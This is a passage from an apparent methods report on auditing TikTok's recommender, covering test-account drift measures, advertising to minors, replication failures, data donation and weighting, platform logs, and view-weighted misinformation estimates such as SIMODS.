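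The researchers call a gradual change in any of their three ratios drift. In each half-hour block, let $P$ be the number of videos on the contested subject, $N$ the number on cooking and $R$ the number on anything else. Among the contested videos, let $F$ be those for the position and $O$ those against it. The second and third ratios run from −1 to 1. The researchers give only these end points, and the simplest formulas that fit are:

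$$A = \frac{P+N}{P+N+R} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{P-N}{P+N} \qquad\qquad D = \frac{F-O}{F+O}$$

Preference-aligned drift is change in $A$. Polarisation-topic drift is change in $T$, which is 1 if all the matching videos are on the contested subject and −1 if they are all about cooking. Polarisation-stance drift is change in $D$, which is 1 if every contested video supports the position. Fitting a line to each measure across the blocks shows whether it is rising or falling.

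Half of the 64 accounts with a single stance had cooking among their seeded interests from the start. Videos of interest quickly rose to around 70% of their feeds, and nearly all were about cooking. Seeding the contested subject again after three days made little difference.

The other 32 accounts, eight per subject, began with the contested subject alone and liked cooking videos only when the feed offered them. Over 15 days, the climate accounts received a total of six videos on their subject, the vaccine accounts 126, the flat-earth accounts 735 and the politics accounts 5,117. Cooking gradually took over the climate, vaccine and flat-earth feeds. In the politics group, cooking settled at about a quarter of the feed, and politics stayed well ahead of it throughout.

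Accounts that began by watching anti-vaccine videos received an average of two videos about vaccines in 15 days, a good result for TikTok. The same recommender will evidently fill a feed with political videos and leave almost none about climate change.

Why it does so is harder to say. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity explains everything, because the leading hashtags on politics and on vaccines have similar numbers of uses, around 20 to 30 million. But those totals include old videos, so a flood of vaccine videos several years ago would leave the total high even if the current supply is low. Part of the displacement also results from how the accounts behaved. An anti-vaccine account skipped pro-vaccine videos within two seconds, and a recommender could easily treat that as a lack of interest in vaccines. The account also liked every cooking video it was shown, and cooking videos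 are plentiful.

The politics accounts mostly got videos from their own side, and the researchers found no significant difference between accounts on the right and accounts on the left, which differs from the Nature result. The remaining four accounts ran in January 2026 and watched both sides equally. In their feeds, $D$ moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, so by the formula above, left-leaning videos rose from about 85% to 90% of the partisan total.

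One careful audit found a Republican skew, and another found that the feed treated one-sided users evenly but skewed left for two-sided ones. Both may be right. Ibrahim and colleagues worked on phones before an election, while Pecher and colleagues worked in a web browser a year or more later, with a different president in office, and gave the recommender a different signal. Nobody can tell from the two papers which of these differences matters, and if a regulator relied on either one, the platform's lawyers would probably cite the other.

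### Advertising to minors

Test accounts work best when the question is narrow and the accounts differ in one setting. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) asked whether TikTok targets advertising at minors. Article 28(2) of the DSA bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Under Article 3(r), only material that the platform is paid to promote counts as an advertisement. A video in which an influencer praises a lipstick does not count if the fee goes to the influencer rather than the platform.

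The researchers, also from the Kempelen Institute, created pairs of accounts in Germany, one registered as a 16- or 17-year-old and the other as a 20- or 21-year-old, with the same gender and interest. The birth date given at registration was TikTok's only indication of a user's age. Both accounts in a pair scrolled at the same time for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. An image model then sorted the videos into formal ads sold by TikTok, creator promotions with TikTok's disclosure label, creator promotions without it, and ordinary videos. It used frames saved during viewing because the labels appear on the screen and can be missing from the video's data.

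The team planned four pairs of accounts but dropped the politics pair because its feeds filled with AI-made satire and Pakistani politics that neither the model nor the human checkers could label reliably. The remaining six accounts, covering beauty, fitness and gaming, received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising of some kind.

Formal ads were delivered largely as the law intends. The three minors received 28 in total, and the three adults received 515. The adults' formal ads matched their interests 10 to 16 percentage points more often than expected from other adults' feeds. The minors' ads showed no consistent pattern, but 28 ads are too few to rule out profiling.

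Creator promotions were different. The researchers calculated a profiling effect, which is the percentage of an account's ads that matched its interest minus the percentage on that subject among ads shown to accounts of the same age with other interests:

| Account | Creator promotions on its interest | Same subject, other accounts of that age | Profiling effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 91.9% | 5.6% | 86.3 |
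| Beauty, adult | 64.2% | 3.7% | 60.5 |
| Fitness, minor | 88.9% | 5.2% | 83.7 |
| Fitness, adult | 91.9% | 24.6% | 67.2 |
| Gaming, minor | 93.2% | 0.0% | 93.2 |
| Gaming, adult | 88.2% | 0.8% | 87.3 |

Solarova and colleagues stress that the minors' figures are five to eight times the adults' effect for formal ads. But the effects for adults' creator promotions are also very large, so TikTok doesn't seem to single out minors. The recommender apparently treats an unlabelled beauty promotion like any other beauty video and sends it to people who watch beauty videos. The legal question is whether that amounts to the targeting the ban was meant to stop, and the researchers argue that the EU should widen the definition.

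Because each combination of age and interest had only one account, an unusual feed could distort any single row. Unusual feeds are unlikely to explain effects above 60 points in all six rows.

### Whom the accounts represent

None of these audits can say what share of all TikTok viewing falls into a category. Suppose users divide into types, and type $k$ makes up a proportion $w_k$ of them and has an average feed share $s_k$. The average user's share is then

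$$S_{\text{users}} = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Test accounts can estimate $s_k$ for the user types that researchers thought to imitate, but they provide no information about $w_k$. In the advertising study, ads of all kinds made up 26.0% of the beauty-loving minor's feed, 5.1% of the fitness fan's and 5.9% of the gamer's. If one minor in ten were like the beauty account and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the average ad share would be 7.6%. If half were like the beauty account, it would be 15.7%. The experiment provides no evidence for either assumption, and real teenagers usually have several interests.

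The accounts are also new. Those in the Nature study ran for a week, and the longest-running in the drift study ran for about 16 days. The recommender may experiment more with a new user than with someone it has tracked for three years. This is a serious gap when auditing complaints about rabbit holes, since many of them concern long use. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining test accounts with real users' data, and researchers can go further by copying a real viewing history into a test account.

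Scripts also simplify how people behave. Accounts that like every matching video, follow every creator and watch 500 videos a day, 50% more than the average *SILC* donor, send a far stronger signal than most people do, while accounts that watch everything for ten seconds send a weaker one. No script yet imitates a teenager who lingers on a sad video without liking it, closes the app, and comes back at midnight.

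TikTok looks for automated accounts and suspends them, because most bot operators aren't researchers. Passive accounts seem to get caught more often, and researchers need them as a neutral comparison. Baumann and colleagues lost their accounts without interests. In the Kempelen Institute's 2025 replication, TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the experiment and 15 more afterwards, mostly ones that only watched and never liked or followed. Faulty proxy servers, which placed some accounts in the wrong country, may also have exposed them as automated. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so quickly that the team had to give up. TikTok could also limit a suspected bot without suspending it, which the researcher might never notice.

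### Running the same audit again

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* is the most direct test of how long audit findings last. In January and February 2025, its researchers reran experiments from Boeker and Urman (2022) and Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). Both earlier studies examined which user actions change the For You feed most.

Just getting the experiments to run took about nine person-months. One study's code lacked essential parts, such as a description of its database, and the link to the other's code was dead. The team also found a design flaw in the earlier work, in which some accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. TikTok had also changed, with about one item in four now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream. The page structure that the software relied on changed several times during the replication. One original script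 had accounts follow a sporting event that was long over.

Both earlier studies found that following a creator was the strongest signal, but in the 2025 replication the strongest signal was watch time. The earlier studies also found that watching more than about 75% of a video added little, whereas in the replication, playing matching videos four times had a marked effect. The similarity between feeds of accounts that behaved alike fell from 35% in the older study to 10% in the replication.

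Part of this may be due to a change in the recommender, and part is due to method. When the team judged personalisation by whether a feed moved towards less popular videos, the accounts with a signal often looked no more personalised than the controls. Comparing hashtags gave a different result. Under the strict Jaccard measure, feeds abroad had roughly a tenth of the similarity that American accounts had with one another. When the team counted any two videos that shared a hashtag as alike, the figures were around 65% abroad and 80% to 90% among the Americans. An auditor could therefore describe the effect of location as enormous or moderate from the same records, depending on the measure.

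The team also used EU data protection law to request the accounts' data from TikTok and compared it with its own logs, a check that every such audit should copy. The viewing history matched almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary people who used TikTok in a web browser, while likes and follows made in the mobile app showed up as expected.

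That discovery affects studies by Pecher et al., Solarova et al. and Baumann et al., which all ran their accounts in browsers and relied partly on likes, bookmarks or follows. If the recommender never received those actions, the feeds they recorded responded to watch time alone. Their main findings could still hold, since the feeds clearly responded to something, but the accounts may have sent a weaker signal than the papers describe.

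Repeated runs would fix some of these problems. Running several identical accounts at once shows how much feeds vary by chance. The replication team repeated some of its own experiments within a short period and found no significant differences, which suggests that chance wasn't the main reason its results differed from the older ones. Running the same protocol every month would show whether a skew, such as the left-leaning one in January 2026, lasts or reflects that month's news. It would also help regulators check whether platforms keep their promises. If TikTok promised to break up sequences of sad videos, an auditor could check using six months of earlier measurements, but not using a single measurement from the previous year.

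For others to repeat an audit, researchers have to publish working code, the exact viewing rules and the list of recommended videos. Without the list, nobody can recalculate an old result or tell whether the recommender changed or people began posting different things. Telling those two explanations apart also requires separate evidence of what people were posting at the time. Repeating an audit doesn't remove bias that every run shares. For example, a hundred runs with new browser accounts that watch only one topic would give a very precise estimate of what TikTok shows such accounts, which may differ from what it shows ordinary users.

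## Viewing records from real users and from the platform

TikTok records what it shows ordinary users, and those in the EU can demand a copy of their own records. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to the personal data that a company processes about them, and they don't have to give a reason. In data donation, researchers ask users to request their data and share it. TikTok also lets users outside the EU download their data, and some of the largest collections of donated data come from Americans.

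### From a request to a donated file

Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024), in *Fulfilling data access obligations*, pooled the experience of twelve donation projects and also requested files from six platforms. On TikTok in May 2024, a user could request the file in the app or a browser and choose between plain text and JSON, which software reads easily. Large platforms usually take a few days to prepare the file. TikTok then sent a notification and left the file available for four or five days, so a participant who missed the notification had to request the file again.

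The participant next uploads the file to the researchers' website. Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, built a tool that deleted private messages, profile details, network addresses and purchase records on the participant's device before anything reached the researchers. Participants had to share their viewing history, which earned them $5, and chose which other fields to share. Most of these, such as likes and searches, earned $1 each. Nearly all participants shared almost every field.

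Paying for donations also attracts cheats. The team compared the links and start times in every pair of donations and found 31 duplicate or near-duplicate files sent under new email addresses. Other people opened new accounts, watched a few videos and tried to donate that history, so the tool rejected any history shorter than three months.

Informed consent takes more than a signed form, because nobody can review a file this long. The median history in the *SILC* study held 46,600 different videos. In *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, German participants could search their files and delete any entry before sending them. No TikTok donor deleted anything from the watch history. People removed things they could read at a glance, such as comments, searches and the names of accounts they followed. A watch history looks like a harmless list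 of links, but the videos may reveal an illness or a sexual orientation. Comments and follower lists also expose other people, and Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, argue that a participant's right to the file doesn't release researchers from protecting those people. An audit of the content mix needs little beyond the watch history, so it can avoid collecting most of this other data.

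### What the file leaves out

Each entry in the watch history gives a link to a video and the time the user started watching it. *SILC* also lists the watch length, but Zannettou and colleagues and *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) found only the link and the time. Auditors may therefore have to estimate watch length from the gaps between entries, as Amnesty International did. Zannettou and colleagues fitted a statistical model that sorted the gaps into two clusters, viewing and breaks, with a boundary at 105 seconds. The boundary depends on how long videos are, and TikTok now carries many longer ones. A 105-second limit would count watching a three-minute video to the end as a break.

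The file also doesn't show how the user came to a video. Hase and colleagues point out that exports don't distinguish a recommended video from one that a friend sent. An audit of the recommender may therefore count videos that the user went looking for. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), which compares ways of getting TikTok data, rates the For You history in donated files as "limited". The files also contain no user reports or moderation decisions.

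Some files lack the watch history. In a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, reported in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), 466 participants submitted their TikTok files, but only 119 of the files included one. The researchers suggest that low or recent activity, privacy settings or export faults may be the reason. If the cause was low activity, the files with a watch history over-represent heavy users.

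The file contains links rather than videos, so researchers have to fetch the videos, and some are no longer available. Zannettou and colleagues retrieved details for 4.1 million of 4.9 million distinct videos (83.4%). For the rest, the uploader or TikTok had deleted the video, or the uploader's account had become private. In *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), researchers recovered an average of about 70% of each donor's history.

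These losses matter most in an audit of harmful content, since TikTok deletes videos for breaking its rules. Let $f$ be the fraction of impressions for which researchers recover the video, and $s$ the category's share among those. Depending on whether none or all of the missing videos belong to the category, the true share $S$ satisfies

$$fs \;\le\; S \;\le\; fs + (1-f)$$

If researchers recover 83% of impressions and find that 10% of them are harmful, the true share is between 8% and 25%. With 70% recovered, the upper limit rises to 37%. The extremes are unlikely, but a researcher who simply reports 10% is assuming that TikTok deletes harmful and harmless videos at the same rate. Researchers can recover more videos by fetching them soon after people watch them, which is a reason to collect short histories repeatedly instead of one long one.

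### What the donated feeds contained

The 347 donors recruited by Zannettou and colleagues supplied 9.2 million views from July 2020 to February 2022. The median donor watched 90 videos a day, but a quarter watched fewer than 41 and a quarter more than 170. Average viewing grew from 107 videos on the first recorded day to more than 200 a day after 80 days. Donors who stayed active for all 120 days analysed showed the same growth, so the increase wasn't simply due to lighter users leaving. A test account that runs for a week can't capture such a slow change.

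In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the same donations to estimate how much of a feed TikTok personalises. They took the first 1,000 videos from each of 220 donors and labelled a video "exploit" if it was linked to the donor's earlier behaviour, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the donor had liked among the previous 50, and "explore" otherwise.

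Two unrelated videos can share a hashtag by chance, so the researchers shuffled videos between donors and applied the same rules. About 20% of the shuffled videos counted as exploit recommendations, compared with a little over half of the real ones. The researchers estimate that TikTok exploits known interests in 30% to 50% of recommendations, and the lower end comes from subtracting the chance matches. The exploit share for five automated accounts that watched, skipped, liked and followed at random was 31%.

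The 40 donors with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the 40 donors with the least personalised feeds. Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that likes and follows drive personalisation. But they classified videos as personalised partly by their resemblance to what the donor had liked or followed, so people who like and follow more will score higher even if the recommender ignores likes and follows. This may be one reason the Kempelen Institute's 2025 replication ranked the signals differently.

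Neither study sorted videos by subject. The Washington Post sorted those in the nearly 900 American viewing histories behind its mental health findings. An award entry for the project describes the histories as the largest database of TikTok user data ever assembled. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Post downloaded 14.8 million videos and assigned topics by searching transcripts and on-screen text for keywords. About one in 11 videos in the feed of a 35-year-old woman with ADHD concerned mental health. The collection is large enough to compare how recommendations for different topics change after someone watches or skips a video, which was the Post's purpose. It is a poor basis for estimating what share of videos in American feeds concerns mental health, because the histories came from people who chose to send them to a newspaper.

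### Who donates

Most people asked to donate their data don't. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked more than 900 German Facebook users to donate. About 80% said they were willing, but only a third of those completed the donation, and people who trusted researchers were more likely to do so. The rate was far lower in the German study that let people delete entries, where 49 of 845 adult TikTok users (5.8%) donated their TikTok data, the lowest rate of the four platforms. TikTok's export typically covered only three months, so the researchers asked again about half a year later, and only 8 of the 49 donated TikTok data again.

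Payment and paperwork both affect who stays in the sample. Zannettou and colleagues advertised to Americans, but 52% of their donors lived in Africa, which the researchers attributed to the higher value of the payment there. Hase and colleagues warn that complicated requests lose people who are less comfortable with technology, and that identity checks lose people who worry about privacy. Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, therefore tested survey designs meant to reduce bias from the start, as a complement to correcting it afterwards.

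Correction usually means weighting, in which each donor counts for more or less depending on how common people like them are in the population. In the following example, the donors have the same ages as the 100 in *SILC*, and the other figures are invented:

| Age | Donors | Proportion of all adult users | Weight per donor | Average sad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 60 | 30% | 0.5 | 12% |
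| 25–34 | 36 | 30% | 0.83 | 8% |
| 35 and over | 4 | 40% | 10 | 3% |

Each group's weight is its share of users divided by its share of donors, so the youngest group's weight is 30% ÷ 60% = 0.5. The unweighted average across donors is 10.2% sad, and the weighted average is 0.3 × 12 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2%. Young donors raised the unweighted average because their share of donors was twice their share of users.

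The correction has a price. The four oldest donors now supply 40% of the result, and if one of them had a feed that was 23% sad instead of 3%, the estimate would rise by two points. A standard formula converts the weights $\omega_i$ into the number of equally weighted donors that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{440} \approx 23$$

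Three quarters of the sample has in effect gone.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting by age assumes that donors resemble non-donors of the same age. If they don't, the error within an age group is

$$\bar s_{\text{donors}} - \bar s_{\text{all}} = (1-r)\,(\bar s_{\text{donors}} - \bar s_{\text{others}})$$

where $r$ is the proportion of the group that donates and each $\bar s$ is an average share. Suppose that 5.8% of the youngest users donate, as in Germany, and that their feeds are 12% sad while other young users' feeds are 6% sad. The true average for the group is then 6.3%, and no weight based on age will change the estimate of 12%. With so few donors, 94% of any difference between them and everyone else ends up in the result. The error could go either way, since people whose feeds upset them may be keen to take part or may not want anyone to see what they watch.

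*Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends giving everyone a questionnaire, including those who refuse to donate, so that researchers can weight by characteristics that explain refusal. For an audit of sad content, useful questions would cover time spent on the app and how often people see such videos. The evidence on what explains refusal is mixed. Trust mattered in the Facebook study, but *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) found that actual sharing depended more on demographic characteristics than on attitudes. If that holds generally, weighting by demographics would correct more of the bias than it would if attitudes mattered more. The same researchers found only a moderate link between saying one would donate and doing so nine months later, so a survey of willingness can't replace a test of actual donation.

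Weighting also can't make up for groups missing from the sample. The German study accepted only adults, Zannettou and colleagues aimed their advertisements at adults, and the youngest age group in *SILC* began at 18. The European Commission's concern about rabbit holes extends to minors, so researchers would have to recruit them too, with whatever parental consent the law requires. Researchers also need to know the make-up of the platform's users. The German researchers set their quotas to match internet users, who differ from TikTok users, and only TikTok has an accurate count of its users by age and activity.

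### Recording the screen

Instead of using TikTok's export file, researchers can record what appears on a volunteer's phone. The volunteer installs an app that takes a screenshot every few seconds or records the screen while TikTok is open. Software then identifies the videos and extracts their captions and, where the interface shows it, which tab was open. The recording can preserve videos that TikTok later deletes and advertising labels that are missing from the videos' data. It can also show whether the user reached a video through the feed or a search.

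Screenshots taken at fixed intervals measure watch time rather than impressions, because a video that plays for longer appears in more of them. User B from the earlier example saw 200 sad videos for 30 seconds each and 200 others for 10 seconds each. With a screenshot every five seconds, about 1,200 would show sad videos and 400 would show others. A researcher who counted screenshots would report 75% sad videos, although the impression share is 50%. Counting each video once fixes most of this error, but a video skipped after one second has only a one-in-five chance of appearing in a screenshot. Continuous screen recording would capture these videos too, but it produces far more data to store and process.

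Screen recording also starts only once the volunteer agrees, so it can't look back at the weeks before a crisis. People may watch differently when they know that someone will see the footage. A donated history, by contrast, covers viewing from before the user had heard of the study. The screen may also show private messages and notifications from other people, which the software has to discard. Asking for this much access is likely to reduce the number of volunteers, which would make the weighting problems worse.

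Collecting feeds without any users is a much lighter method. *Mapping Platform-Mediated Proximities With the TikTok Global Observatory* (Romano, Schueler and colleagues, 2026) describes an archive that has loaded TikTok's website four times a day in 197 countries and territories since December 2022, without logging in. Each visit captures about eight videos. The archive continuously records what TikTok shows logged-out visitors, but it does not cover personalised feeds.

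### The platform's own logs

Without recruiting volunteers, TikTok can log every impression for every user, including minors and people who would never join a study, and can link each impression to the platform's labels and moderation decisions. *The Great Data Standoff* notes that TikTok's privacy policy lists the content characteristics it detects in videos among the data it describes, but neither donated files nor TikTok's research interface provides these characteristics. According to Romano and colleagues, the tools that platforms offer researchers don't include individual users' impressions, and the legal routes to such data are separate from those tools.

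TikTok has reportedly used its records to review a real teenager's feed at least once. On 19 August 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok's executives about an internal company report from March 2023 that Bloomberg had described earlier that month. The report concerned a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2022. The letter, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), cites Bloomberg's reporting that TikTok examined the 7,563 videos he viewed in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. TikTok reportedly found that 73% of them, roughly 5,500, contained themes such as sadness or personal struggles and that nearly 10% broke its own rules.

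Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, reported for Bloomberg that the document came out of litigation against social media companies and is under a court seal. The public therefore has the percentages but not the definitions behind them. A video about a breakup and a video about suicide might both count as a personal struggle, and neither the letter nor Carville's article says whether people or software sorted the videos. The senators asked TikTok for the full report and its underlying data. TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and invested in systems and teams that remove rule-breaking content.

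Even at second hand, the case is good evidence that a feed can be measured from logs. TikTok could list what one account had viewed over two weeks, sort thousands of videos by theme and check them against its rules. A donated history would probably have been missing many of the rule-breaking videos because of deletions. A company with TikTok's resources can plainly do this work on a larger scale too. An audit that drew 100 impressions at random from each of 1,000 teenagers would have 100,000 videos to label, about 13 times as many as in this review.

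The 73% figure is weak evidence about typical users. TikTok reviewed this account after a death, and a feed picked for that reason is likely to be worse than most. The boy also viewed six times as many videos a day as the median donor in the study by Zannettou and colleagues, and his account was in a control group for which TikTok had switched off its safeguard against repetitive content. Without the same figure for other 16-year-olds, nobody can tell how unusual his feed was. The review shows that the recommender can deliver a feed like this one, and TikTok could use the same logs to measure how often it does so.

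Platform logs also need checking, because the platform decides what counts as a view and which events to keep, and its records can have gaps. Every file that Zannettou and colleagues received lacked two months of likes, and they suspected a fault in TikTok's logging. A regulator with access to the logs could compare them with the histories of consenting donors. It could also compare them with the scripted activity of test accounts, as the Kempelen Institute's team did with TikTok's export.

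## Samples of videos weighted by views

Outsiders can estimate what people saw without anyone's viewing record, because TikTok publishes a view count for every public video. If video $j$ has $v_j$ views, and $y_j$ is 1 when it belongs to the category and 0 when it doesn't, the category's share of impressions is

$$S = \frac{\sum_j v_j\,y_j}{\sum_j v_j}$$

Researchers can't label millions of videos by hand, so they draw a view-weighted sample, in which each video's chance of selection is proportional to its views. The fraction of sampled videos in the category then estimates $S$ directly. Suppose a collection has one false video with a million views and 100 accurate videos with 10,000 views each. The false video is about 1% of the collection but has half the views, so on average half of view-weighted draws would select it.

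An account type's share of uploads can differ widely from its share of views. *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (Guinaudeau, Guinaudeau and Subtil, 2026) analysed 964,000 videos about that autumn's protests. The videos had 16 billion views in total. Media accounts posted 1.6% of the videos but received 19% of the views. Videos showing violence received 14% of all views, and 56% of those went to media accounts.

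A view count doesn't record who watched. View-weighted samples can therefore estimate a category's share of all impressions, but not its share of what a typical user sees, how many users see a lot of it, or how many such videos users see in a row. The count also combines views from the For You feed with views from searches, profile pages and links from friends, and it includes viewers in other countries. The three researchers say their results don't rule out effects of personalised recommendations, and they are now asking users to donate their watch histories.

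### How SIMODS built its sample

The most developed example is SIMODS, short for Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically. Science Feedback, a non-profit that reviews scientific claims, runs it with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, the monitoring group Check First and three fact-checking organisations. They measured misinformation on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in spring 2025 and again that October.

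For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, the team first asked all six platforms for 200,000 random posts per language, citing Article 40(12) of the DSA. Only LinkedIn supplied them. X refused, saying the project didn't meet the DSA's requirements, and by February 2026 it had not answered an appeal made over a year earlier. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their research interfaces, which return posts matching a query and can't produce a random sample.

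The team therefore collected posts by keyword on every platform except LinkedIn. Fact-checkers chose about 100 keywords per language on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral terms, such as "Zelensky" or "migrants", and half were either ambiguous terms, such as "vaccine side effects", or terms typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The fact-checkers tested each keyword and dropped any in the second half that returned no viral misinformation among the first 20 results.

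On TikTok, Check First's software ran the searches daily while imitating a local user, and the team added videos from the research interface. The October collection contained 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views across the six platforms, including 106,722 TikTok videos with 2.5 billion views.

Many posts matched a keyword without being about the topic. The team took a random sample of 20,000 posts for each platform and language and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to discard irrelevant ones, such as celebrity gossip, sport and events outside Europe. The model filtered TikTok videos using their transcripts, so it had little information about videos that made their claims only in on-screen text.

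The team then drew a view-weighted sample large enough to leave about 500 relevant posts per platform and country. The TikTok videos in the sample averaged about 302,000 views, compared with 23,000 in the whole TikTok collection. The sample may still underrepresent the most-viewed videos. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) cites the software function used for the draw, which by default selects each post at most once. A video with 2% of all views should fill about ten of 500 places, but under that setting it would fill only one.

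In each country one fact-checker labelled the whole sample, and a second independently labelled a random fifth of it. They agreed on 85% of the posts that both had labelled and settled the rest by discussion. Five of their labels enter the results. The last column of this table is worked back from the percentages that Science Feedback published for TikTok:

| Label | Meaning | Per 100 TikTok videos |
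|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | States or clearly implies a verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm | 19 |
| Borderline | Feeds a misleading narrative without necessarily containing a falsehood | 20 |
| Abusive | Hate speech, insults, spam or incitement, without misinformation | 4 |
| Credible | Gives accurate information on an important public matter | 24 |
| Unverifiable | Mostly opinion, which nobody can rate true or false | 33 |

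The fact-checkers didn't try to judge whether a false claim was deliberate, because a single post rarely shows that. They left out posts that were irrelevant, deleted, in another language or impossible to classify.

### What the 25% is a share of

Science Feedback's main figure divides the misinformation by the sum of three of the five labels:

$$P_{\text{misinformation}} = \frac{N_{\text{misinformation}}}{N_{\text{misinformation}} + N_{\text{credible}} + N_{\text{unverifiable}}}$$

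For TikTok in October that is 19 out of 76, or 25%, with a 95% interval of 22.6% to 27.5%. The formula leaves out borderline and abusive videos. Including them in the denominator would give 19%. Including them in both the numerator and the denominator gives what Science Feedback calls "problematic" content, which was 43% on TikTok (40.6% to 45.9%).

| Platform | Misinformation, March–April 2025 | Misinformation, October 2025 | Problematic, October 2025 |
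|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% | 25.0% | 43.2% |
| Facebook | 13.4% | 14.9% | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 8.5% | 12.3% | 27.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 10.6% | 31.8% |
| Instagram | 8.0% | 7.7% | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% | 1.0% | 4.1% |

None of these figures is a share of the whole feed. A cooking video or a football clip can't enter the denominator, however many people watch it. If $q$ is the proportion of all impressions that the denominator covers, and $P_{\text{other}}$ is the misinformation share among the rest, the share of the whole feed is

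$$S = qP_{\text{misinformation}} + (1-q)P_{\text{other}}$$

SIMODS measures neither $q$ nor $P_{\text{other}}$. If $P_{\text{other}}$ were zero, misinformation would make up 1.25% of the feed at a $q$ of 5%, and 5% at a $q$ of 20%. In the first wave, TikTok's misinformation share fell from about 20% to 11.2% when Amarasinghe and colleagues divided by all the posts that fact-checkers had labelled, including the irrelevant ones. Those posts had already passed the keyword search and the model's filter, so the share of the whole feed could be far lower.

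The narrow denominator is reasonable. Experts consulted on the EU's disinformation indicators recommended comparing misinformation with other content on similar topics, and someone who gets health advice from TikTok might well want to know how much of it is false. But the figure can be misleading when people quote it without the topic restriction. The body of Science Feedback's report says that a quarter of posts "regarding the topics we investigated" contain false or misleading information, while its executive summary gives "~25% of exposure-weighted posts" and doesn't mention the topics in that sentence.

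The 25% figure also pools equal-sized samples from four countries, so Slovakia counts as much as France, which has over ten times as many people. In October, the TikTok figure was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain. Weighting each country by its TikTok views would give a different total, probably a higher one.

LinkedIn's 1% comes from random posts that LinkedIn supplied, while the TikTok videos had to match a keyword, and the team picked half of the keywords partly because they turned up in misleading claims. LinkedIn may well carry less misinformation than TikTok, but some of the 24-point gap probably comes from this difference in sampling.

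### How far the result depends on the keywords

Science Feedback argues that weighting by views corrects for how the platforms' search engines rank videos. If TikTok's search ranks dubious videos low, a widely viewed one still has a high chance of entering the sample. The correction works only for videos that the searches return, so a popular false video that matches none of the keywords, or that the search never shows, cannot enter the sample.

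The choice of keywords can change the estimate. Suppose misinformation accounts for 10% of the views of videos found with neutral keywords and 40% of the views of videos found with the other keywords. If each group of keywords supplies half the views, the estimate is 25%. If the second group supplies a quarter, it is 17.5%. The team balanced the number of keywords in each group but could not control how many views each group contributed.

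Amarasinghe and colleagues used the spring data to test how sensitive the estimates were to the choice of keywords. They drew new keyword lists at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculated the share each time. For TikTok, the interval around 20.1% widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%. Adding uncertainty about the labels moved it to 14.8–26.9%. For French TikTok videos alone, the interval widened from 37.5–48.9% to 21.7–52.1%. Labelling errors changed the estimates somewhat but widened the intervals much less than the keywords did.

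Even these wider intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Redrawing a list shows the effect of losing known keywords, but not what keywords that nobody thought of would have returned. It also can't reveal a bias shared by the whole list, such as the one introduced by dropping ambiguous keywords that turned up no viral misinformation. The researchers had keyword records only for TikTok, YouTube and X, so Facebook's interval barely widened. Facebook's figure therefore looks more certain than TikTok's only because it was tested less.

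### Whether misinformation rose between the waves

Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* put TikTok at 20.2% in the spring wave, with an interval of 17.7% to 22.6%. The October interval starts at 22.6%. If the two samples are treated as independent, the rise is 4.8 points, plus or minus about 3.5, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. The "problematic" share rose more, from 34.1% to 43.2%.

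Science Feedback's spring interval with keyword uncertainty, 14.8–26.9%, includes the October figure. Dismissing the difference between the two waves for that reason would be somewhat unfair, because the interval describes uncertainty about the level of misinformation. Both waves used the same keyword framework, so a keyword that inflated the spring figure probably inflated the October one too. Subtracting one figure from the other cancels part of that error, but not all of it, because the news changes what a keyword returns.

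The change in collection method is a bigger worry. TikTok granted access to its research interface too late for the spring wave, so only the October sample includes videos from it. YouTube's interface was also new in October. TikTok and YouTube are the only two platforms where Science Feedback reports a significant rise in misinformation, and the interfaces may have supplied a different kind of video. Science Feedback also says in one place that it kept TikTok videos published from July onwards and in another that it kept only October's. The difference matters because older videos have had longer to gather views.

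A real increase in AI-generated misinformation could also plausibly explain the rise. In October, 24% of the misinformation on TikTok was AI-generated, often health advice from invented doctors. That is six of the 25 points, more than the whole increase. But Science Feedback didn't measure AI-generated misinformation in the spring, so it's unknown how much of it was new.

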